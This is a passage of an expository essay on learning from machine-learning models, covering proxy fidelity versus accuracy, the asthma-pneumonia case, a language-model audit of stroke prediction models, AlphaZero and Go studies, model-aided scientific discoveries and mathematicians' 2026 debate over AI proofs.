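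Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the use. Li estimates that each additional correct prediction of a click is worth about a tenth of a US cent to Kuaishou, and that a daily user sees around 25,000 streams a year on which the company could earn money, so the 1.3 points that logistic regression gives up would cost about 35 cents per user per year. That is a lot of money for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, few of whom need to know why it showed them a particular stream. A hospital might accept the same loss of accuracy if its doctors could then notice when the model was using a wrong test result. That benefit isn't guaranteed, though, since people who could read the formula for apartment prices were worse at noticing an absurd prediction than people who couldn't.

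A replacement model will also give some applicants a different decision, even if it is exactly as accurate as the original. Parikh cites a study in which the choice between equally good models changed the classification of more than 10% of people. An organization that switches will still need the old model to explain its past decisions.

Replacing a black box with a readable model doesn't help people who have no control over which model is used. The Austrian phone customer couldn't make Dun & Bradstreet use a different scoring system, and a better one would not have told her why the existing one had marked her down. Even a readable model would not help her if the company kept it secret. For image recognition, language and other tasks where no readable model is nearly as accurate, people who want that accuracy have to use a black box and explain it as well as they can.

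## When does an account of the model tell us something about the world?

People read a proxy either to find out how a black box works or to learn about loans, diseases or DNA. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that researchers had confused these aims and were judging both by one standard. He called the work rule extraction *for* neural networks when the aim is to understand a network, and rule extraction *using* neural networks when the aim is to get accurate, readable rules. In the second case, the network is only a tool for finding the rules. He considered accurate rules the main goal, since people have little reason to use a network unless it predicts better than the alternatives.

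The usual standard for judging extracted rules came from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's 1995 survey. Its criteria were fidelity to the network, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency (whether rules from different training runs classify cases the same way). Zhou showed that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network gets a test case wrong, rules that copy the error lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity.

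Take the earlier example, in which a black box is right on 90 of 100 cases and a proxy agrees with it on 95. If *k* of the 5 disagreements fall on the black box's errors, the proxy's accuracy in per cent is

90 + *k* − (5 − *k*) = 85 + 2*k*,

which lies anywhere from 85% to 95%. Raising the proxy's fidelity to 100% would bring its accuracy to exactly 90%. That is an improvement if *k* is 2 or less and a loss if *k* is 3 or more. A proxy that was right on all 100 cases would have a fidelity of only 90%.

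Zhou's team encountered this problem in 2003, when one setting of their program gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy and another gave the reverse. His solution was to ignore fidelity when we want accurate rules, and accuracy when we want to understand the network. TREPAN's tree for promoters matched the true answers slightly more often than it matched the network, so by this standard it was better as a set of rules about DNA than as an account of the network.

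Zhou's advice settles which score to use, but a high accuracy score is still limited evidence about the world. It shows that the rules predict new cases that resemble the old ones, but not why the rules work or whether they would keep working if people acted on them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

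The rule was still dangerous as a guide to treatment. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die without it, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a 5% risk for asthma patients. But that prediction is right only while they keep getting intensive care, so if the hospital uses it to decide to send them home, their risk rises to 25%.

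The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed removing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive care, so a network might predict a lower risk for them because they were pregnant. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them see the weight and change it.

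Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM, with extra terms for a few pairs of features, to the records of 14,199 of these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. It learned the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. Patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, also had a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The predicted risk jumped at about age 67, which might reflect retirement and its effects on health insurance, or an accident of the data.

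These patterns partly reflect how doctors and hospitals behave, but the model can still be useful for some purposes. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the original model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, and the model predicts that well.

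Repairing the model takes information it doesn't contain. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero or make it positive, but she can't learn from the records how large it should be, because they include few asthma patients who got ordinary care.

### Is opacity the main obstacle?

The readable rule let the researchers notice the asthma pattern, but they needed to know about intensive care to interpret it. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues more generally that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that the model's complexity matters much less.

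One of Sullivan's examples is a simple model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of coins on a checkerboard stand for people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but the model shows only that mild preferences could produce segregation. To explain why an actual city is segregated, we also need evidence that such preferences influence where its residents move. Sullivan says researchers found limited evidence of this about twenty years later.

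She then compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to read:

- A network classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so there is little link uncertainty. The network can help a doctor explain why a mole needs a biopsy, although its training images showed mostly white skin.
- A network called Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspect that this is because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests reveals little about who will develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
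- A network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling gay and straight people apart. Its developers argued that this supported a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and to the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones, and Sullivan cites other evidence against the theory.

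We learn much more from the mole network than from the face network, so Sullivan concludes that the difference must come from the evidence for the link, not from how opaque the networks are.

The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are opaque. Testing that would require comparing an opaque model with a readable one, with the same outside evidence for both. The two obstacles are also hard to separate in practice. People could challenge the hormone theory partly because they had found out that the network responded to grooming. If they had known only its score, they wouldn't have known which link to investigate.

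Sullivan argues that scientists can learn from a model only if they have a general idea of how it works. They can get this from its training procedure and from maps of the image regions it relies on. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that when mistakes would do more harm, scientists need both stronger outside validation and more transparency. This brings her closer to the researchers who rejected the pneumonia networks.

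Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the missing evidence. Schelling invented his rules, so it was an open question whether they had anything to do with real cities, whereas a machine learning model is fitted to observations. According to Jensen, scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the dependencies the model has found. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". Her account fits the asthma case better than Sullivan's. Nobody doubted that the rule was connected to real patients, but the rule left out the reason they survived.

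Páez points out in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that a simple scientific model represents something in the world, whereas a surrogate model, or proxy, represents another model. A person who wants to learn about pneumonia from a proxy therefore needs evidence that the proxy matches the black box and separate evidence that the black box is right about pneumonia.

### What a language model found in 32 stroke models

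Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured both steps on the same models. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical features for each of 19,435 patients at entry. They trained eight clean models, one for each combination of four model types (logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, boosted trees and a neural network) and two outcomes (death within six months, and death or dependency at six months). The training data came from the 11,749 patients who entered before April 1995, and the 7,686 later patients were kept for testing.

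Liu and Yang then made three copies of each clean model and planted one flaw in each copy. Eight copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women with one type of severe stroke. Eight reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age. The other eight had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159. The subgroup and step flaws changed the log-odds by 1, which would change a patient's risk from 20% to about 40% or about 8%.

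The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. It could run calculations and get a model's output for any patient it made up, but it couldn't see the model's internals or any patient records. Its instructions were to describe the model in a formula, list the model's problems and list any relationships a doctor wouldn't expect. They didn't mention planted flaws. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times.

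Astra's formulas closely reproduced the models' log-odds on the later patients, with a mean *R*² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard formula that Liu and Yang fitted themselves. But Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, against 42 in the standard one. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician couldn't take in such a formula at a glance. A program can test it, but people would still need something shorter to read.

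Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list, though its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. The study therefore doesn't show how well Astra would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

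Seeing the models' weights would probably not have helped much. For the two clean neural networks, Astra's formulas had a mean *R*² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used networks trained on simulated patients, so the relationships in the data were known exactly. With a tool for calculations, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, even when the network had 38,401 weights, and it did as well with queries alone as with the weights. Without the tool, it could read small networks directly from their weights but became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

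Liu and Yang trained one simulated network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated these women's risk. With the calculation tool, Astra identified the group in all six runs. But Astra could tell from its queries only that the network rated the women's risk lower than their other features would suggest. To find out whether the women really died less often or the records missed their deaths, someone would need evidence from outside the network.

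### Problems that were too small to matter

Astra reported far more problems in the stroke models than Liu and Yang had planted. It listed 1,132 in all and averaged 17.3 per run even on the clean models. A program could check 1,089 of these reports against the models, and 655 of them, or 60%, failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

Most of the failed reports described something the model really did. To pass the check, a feature had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. In 412 of the failed reports, the feature existed but was smaller than that. Nearly all of these features were steps in the boosted trees and boosting machines, whose outputs rise and fall in small steps. Their median size was 0.15, which would move a patient's risk from 20% to 22.5%. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of the patients but not on average.

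The remaining 164 reports, 15% of those a program could check, described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. This 15% is the better estimate of how often Astra misdescribed the models, although Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results. The reports of small steps are true of the model, but a hospital would have to sort through them to find the one flaw that could harm patients. A program could do much of this sorting, because it can test each report by querying the model.

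### From the model to the patients

In the eight clean models, Astra found 601 relationships that were not on Liu and Yang's list of established risk factors. Liu and Yang tested whether a relationship held in the later patients by adding it to a regression that already contained all 25 features. The relationship counted as holding if its effect had the predicted direction and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

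Only 68 of the 601 relationships (11%) held, compared with 6% of random pairs of features with random directions. Liu and Yang also ran a regression scan, which searched the training data for the strongest relationships without using the models. Of its 101 candidates, 28% held.

The scan's higher rate is partly due to its shorter list. It contained only the strongest candidates for each outcome, while Astra's list combined everything from three runs on each of four models. For a fairer comparison, Liu and Yang first applied the same test to the training patients and kept only the relationships that passed:

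| Source | Held in later patients, as proposed | Held in later patients, after the check on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's reading of the models | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

After the check, Astra and the scan did about equally well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (confidence interval −11 to 16). Astra had proposed some relationships several times because they appeared in several models. When each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's and 22 of the scan's held, and 16 of these were found by both. Using a powerful language model to read four types of model therefore yielded three relationships that a simple search of the data had missed.

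Astra's formulas were faithful to models that had learned a good deal of noise, so the formulas included that noise too. Astra's estimates of which relationships would hold were only a weak guide. The test may also have rejected some real relationships that were too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients. And because the trial is public and much analysed, Astra may have already known some of its results, which would inflate its 11%.

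This is one dataset, and stroke doctors had already chosen and studied the features. People might learn more from a model in areas they know less about, and researchers have confirmed some discoveries that began with a model.

### Checks on a pattern

A pattern in a model is only a guess until someone tests it on cases that played no part in building the model. Resampling the old cases isn't enough. In the simulations, Liu and Yang trained three networks on different resamples of the same patients. All three showed an interaction between two laboratory values, although the process that generated the data contained no such interaction. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation to anyone who didn't know how Liu and Yang had made the data.

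It also matters where the new data come from. The asthma pattern would hold year after year in any hospital that sends asthma patients to intensive care, but it would probably disappear or reverse in one that gave them ordinary care. The stroke relationships that held in later patients were tested within a single trial. However, Liu and Yang found that all 68 kept their direction whichever of the larger countries they left out, so the relationships are less likely to reflect the habits of one country's hospitals.

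To act on a pattern, people also need evidence about what happens when something changes. A randomised experiment is the most direct way to get it. The stroke trial was one, but it randomised patients' treatment (aspirin, heparin, both or neither), not their ages, symptoms or blood pressures, so its randomisation can't show whether Astra's relationships are causal. For asthma, an experiment would mean withholding intensive care from people who probably need it. Researchers could instead compare hospitals with different admission policies, but they would have to assume that the hospitals' asthma patients were otherwise similar, or adjust for the differences.

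An experiment may also leave the mechanism uncertain. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of the old theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up the filth often improved people's health, as the theory implied. Germ theory predicted the same pattern, so more observations of smells and outbreaks could not have shown which theory was right. Scientists needed new kinds of evidence that separated exposure to microbes from exposure to bad air.

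McCormick therefore wants anyone who claims to have found a mechanism to do at least one of three things: state the assumptions that rule out rival explanations, run a test for which the rival explanations predict different results, or report the rival explanations that remain. He is especially worried about language models because they can quickly turn ambiguous results into one fluent story. He argues that even a list of possible causes doesn't help much unless it makes clear which ones are incompatible and what evidence would decide between them.

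One way to look for rival accounts is to compare many equally good models, known as a Rashomon set. If a feature matters in one of these models but not in another, the data don't show that we need it to predict the outcome. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) adds that a feature's importance depends on what else the analyst recorded. In the paper's credit data, the percentage of an applicant's accounts with an unpaid balance seemed important for predicting default when it was the only feature. With other features included, some good models no longer relied on it, but an outside estimate of the applicant's risk remained important in every good model.

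Analysts can add a feature only if someone has recorded it. Suppose a lender doesn't know which applicants are about to lose their jobs. The best formula for those applicants may differ from the best formula for everyone else, and each may fit the whole dataset somewhat worse than a compromise between them. To include both formulas, Donnelly and colleagues consider a set of models that allows a larger error than usual. They measure a recorded feature's importance in every model in the set and report the range. If the range excludes zero, the feature matters in all of them.

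The tolerance must also allow for chance in the sample. For an error rate between 0 and 1, the extra allowance is

√(ln(*C*/δ) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of cases, *C* is an upper limit on the number of models in the set, and δ is the accepted probability of missing a model that belongs there. With up to a million models and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 2.9 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 9.2 points for 1,000. A small dataset therefore lets in many more rivals, and the range of importance may become too wide to be useful.

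The allowance for unrecorded features is harder to set, because the analyst has to judge how much they matter without seeing them. Donnelly and colleagues prove that the range very probably contains the feature's true importance if the allowance is large enough and the class of models rich enough.

Even then, a feature's importance is only its usefulness for prediction. The rule learner, the logistic regression and the GAM all linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Their agreement was good evidence that asthma patients in those hospitals died less often, but it gave doctors no reason to think they could safely send an asthma patient home.

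## What have people learned from models that outperform them?

Board games offer some of the clearest evidence that people can learn from a model they cannot read. Chess and Go are free of noise, whereas the stroke models had learned noise, which is partly why most of the relationships a language model found in them failed to hold in later patients. A program that beats every human player may simply calculate faster, but may also have learned ideas that people have missed and could use.

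### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers could work out many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. The overlap seems to be partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another strong chess network, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers.

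Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They found the ideas in five steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in its training.
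2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred and several sequences that it rated lower.
3. They looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the preferred sequence from the others. This direction is what they call a concept.
4. They kept only the concepts that another program could learn from examples.
5. They kept only the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games.

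The third step is a small optimization problem. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the list of numbers in one layer of the network after *t* moves of the preferred sequence, and *z*⁻ₜ the same list for a worse sequence. The researchers want a list of weights *v* for which

*v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

and among all such lists they choose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the preferred sequence went through (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 2) while the worse one went through (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 4). The second number is higher at both steps of the preferred sequence, so a concept that puts all its weight on the second number would satisfy the condition. One of the layers they searched has 16,384 numbers, which is why they need a rule that favours simple answers. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's preferred moves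 avoid.

In the fourth step, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

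To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues fed human and AlphaZero games through AlphaZero's network and checked which set reconstructed each concept better. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. A concept that passes is rare in the sampled human games, at least as the network represents them. Grandmasters might still know an idea they seldom play, so the test doesn't fully establish that a concept is new to people.

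### Teaching the grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
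|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn and then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, despite the usual principle of not trading a more valuable piece for less valuable ones. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

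The grandmasters learned only from examples, without a name or description for any concept. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may not fully capture them. The study therefore supports the idea that experts can learn something from a model without anyone putting it into words.

How much the grandmasters learned is uncertain because the study had no control group. No one solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations in between, or after seeing its play in unrelated positions instead. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles at random, but the second set may still have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only that the answers tend to be strange, and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already search for such moves. Schut and colleagues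 could have tested this by showing some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student programs.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, so the ordinary standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.32. That puts the gain close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. They fairly describe the study as a proof of concept.

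### Go after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data, because decades of professional players' moves are on record and superhuman programs arrived at a known time. AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and programs that anyone could run followed in 2017.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. By this measure, the quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

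Players could have achieved this by memorizing the program's moves. Shin and colleagues ran several checks, and memorization does not fully explain the results of any of them:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too.
- Play improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left every earlier game behind by move 21.
- Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred moves, which would have taken them out of any sequence they had memorized.

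The evidence that players learned something general is therefore good. One remaining weakness is that a program evaluates their play. If professionals train with programs that resemble KataGo, they may pick up its mistakes as well as its strengths, and the measure would count both as improvement.

Shin and colleagues also argue that players improved by trying new moves. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the data. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

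However, novel moves can't directly account for much of the overall improvement. Each game has only one novel move out of as many as 60 analyzed, so the extra 0.51 points add less than 0.01 to the average. Novel moves could still have helped indirectly, for instance by leading to positions that players then studied.

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that Go players had begun to play more alike. They studied the standard corner patterns that professionals have refined over centuries, defining each as the first eight moves in a corner. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never occurred before 2017, but its share soon rose to 18.7%. The share of the four most common patterns rose from between 8% and 13% to as much as 37%.

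Another measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. The same values would result from 200 equally common patterns before and 20 after. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can abandon the old sequences early but mostly replace them with the same few new patterns.

The change was largest among the strongest players. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because the programs don't explain their moves, only the best players know enough to work out why a pattern is good and how to continue after it. That is plausible, but the strongest players may also have copied the programs more diligently, and counting patterns can't distinguish copying a move from understanding it.

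### Did the players learn from explanations?

AlphaGo's developers published its Go games, so players saw its moves but had to guess the reasons for them. Leela Zero, which became publicly available in October 2017, also showed the other moves it had evaluated, its estimated chance of winning after each one, and the moves it predicted would follow.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this difference to study what players need to see in order to learn. They analysed 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. On average, a human move lowered the chance of winning by 3.52 percentage points compared with the program's choice. In each player's first 50 moves of a game, this gap barely shrank after AlphaGo's victory but shrank markedly after Leela Zero's release.

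South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months. Players who were serving had little opportunity to use the programs, so they provided a comparison group. The gap shrank for players with access and stayed roughly flat for those in the military. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from something else that affected all professionals, such as a change in tournament rules. But players in the military also practised less and played in at most one tournament a month, so the programs may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

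Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning rather than from its moves alone. Karlsson, an essayist who has written about the same data, doubts this explanation. Doubt is reasonable because Leela Zero also gave players query access, meaning they could run it on any position they liked, whereas AlphaGo's published games were a fixed record. A professional could enter a move from yesterday's game, see the estimated chance of winning fall, then try another move and see it rise. This kind of practice might have helped even if the program had shown only its preferred move and a score.

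Leela Zero also gives only a thin explanation of its moves. A continuation shows what happens after a move, and a percentage estimates how good the move is, but neither gives a principle that applies to other positions, so the players had to find the principles themselves. To separate the effect of seeing the best move from the effect of seeing alternatives and continuations, researchers could give two groups of players free use of the program. One group would see only its best move, and the other would also see the alternatives and continuations. Both groups would then be tested without the program.

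### Discoveries in science

Scientists have also used trained models to discover things nobody knew, and in the best cases they have confirmed the result without relying on the model. One example is a theorem about knots, which in mathematics are closed loops. Mathematicians describe a knot with quantities that stay the same however it is bent. Some of these quantities come from geometry and others from algebra, and the connection between the two was poorly understood.

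Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a neural network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that the signature was related to the geometric quantities. The researchers then used feature attribution to see which inputs affected the prediction most. Three stood out, and a network that used only these three did almost as well.

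The mathematicians on the team combined the three numbers into a new quantity they called the slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature. In their first version, the limit on the difference depended only on the knot's volume. They found counterexamples, added another geometric quantity to the limit, and proved the corrected version.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attributions can be misleading, but here a misleading attribution would only have wasted some of the mathematicians' time, because they used it to decide where to look and then proved the theorem themselves. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review of the paper that deep learning played only a small part in the knot result, and that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. If he is right, the case is still a good example of learning from a model, but the model didn't have to be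 a black box.

Cranmer and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, extracted formulas instead of a list of important features. They built networks that represent a physical system as objects passing numbers to one another, and trained the networks to pass as few numbers as possible. They then searched for short formulas that reproduce those numbers. On simulated particles, they recovered the force laws used in the simulation.

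They also used the method on a problem whose answer they didn't know, predicting how concentrated dark matter is at a given place from the clumps of matter nearby. To see how well the results would generalize, they left the densest regions out of the training data. In the kinds of region used for training, the average error was 0.063 for the network and 0.081 for the formula. In the densest regions, the network's error rose to 0.142 but the formula's only to 0.089. The formula predicted the densest regions better because it didn't copy the network there, which supports Zhou's point that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. The dark matter was simulated, so applying the formula to the actual universe would require further evidence.

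In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to look for antibiotics, and could test the results in a laboratory. They measured how well about 39,000 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained the networks on these measurements, and used the networks to score some 12 million other compounds. For the promising ones, they searched for a small part of the molecule that was enough by itself to get a high score. Compounds that share such a part may belong to a common class, which gives chemists a structure to vary and improve.

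The team tested 283 compounds and found a new class that works against drug-resistant staphylococci, including in infected mice. These experiments show that the compounds work, whether or not the network's predictions actually depended on the highlighted parts. Chemistry is a favourable field for this kind of discovery because a chemist can test hundreds of predictions and discard the failures, while a doctor who acts on a wrong pattern can harm a patient.

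Scientists have also found useful patterns with readable models. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin reports that her group and a team of radiologists found a type of asymmetry between the breasts that can predict cancer years in advance. Her laboratory specializes in interpretable models, so the finding isn't evidence that people need a black box to make such discoveries.

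### Proofs that are correct but poorly understood

Unlike most other outputs of a model, a proof doesn't require anyone to trust the model, because mathematicians can verify the theorem by checking each step. But they also want to know why the theorem is true and what else the method could prove, and they can check every line of a long proof without learning either.

Learning from models that outperform people became a pressing problem in 2026. According to *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, OpenAI announced on 8 September that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem concerns the equations of fluid motion, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in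 Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) describes the declaration as a sign of growing alarm among mathematicians in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

The declaration objects to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. It argues that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal", which is conceptual understanding and insight. It also warns that producing true-or-false statements ever faster could destroy the conditions new ideas need to develop.

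Mathematicians had made similar arguments a few months earlier. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June. Harris (2026), who helped write the declaration, describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematical work, not its real product.

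Stanislav Smirnov, one of the 25 medallists, told 中国新闻周刊 that two friends had compared mathematicians who complain about AI proofs to labourers who resent being replaced by an excavator. He replied that the right comparison is to an excavator at an archaeological dig, which works faster but may smash the finds. He thinks the ideas people find while exploring a conjecture may be more important than a lengthy proof of it.

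The mathematician Sang-il Oum complains in a Korean news report (정, 2026, *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*) that some companies and individuals care only about having solved an open problem and neglect understanding the solution and developing it further. He says that people with no mathematical training are also writing more and more papers that they don't understand themselves, and that these are often very unpleasant to read.

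The mathematician Timothy Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, objects that it treats understanding as the one right goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means, while others want understanding and see problems as a way to get it. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and also didn't sign, is closer to the first group. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so.

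Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he cites the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades and runs to thousands of pages. No single mathematician can fully absorb it, and Nguyen expects that AI proofs will also need groups of mathematicians to interpret them. He doesn't think this is necessarily a drawback.

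Nguyen is right that a proof can be useful before anyone understands it, and that people can study it afterwards, but Oum complains that too few people do. An important difference between the classification and an AI proof is that each part of the classification had an author who understood that part and could answer questions about it, even if no one person understood the whole.

Gowers gives an example of what people can learn from a problem they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those, and so on:

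| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

The last row is constant, and 6 is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that the differences for fourth powers likewise end at 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and that the pattern continues for higher powers. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied such differences at school, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. If someone had given him a finished proof, he would have been spared the work but probably wouldn't have made the discovery.

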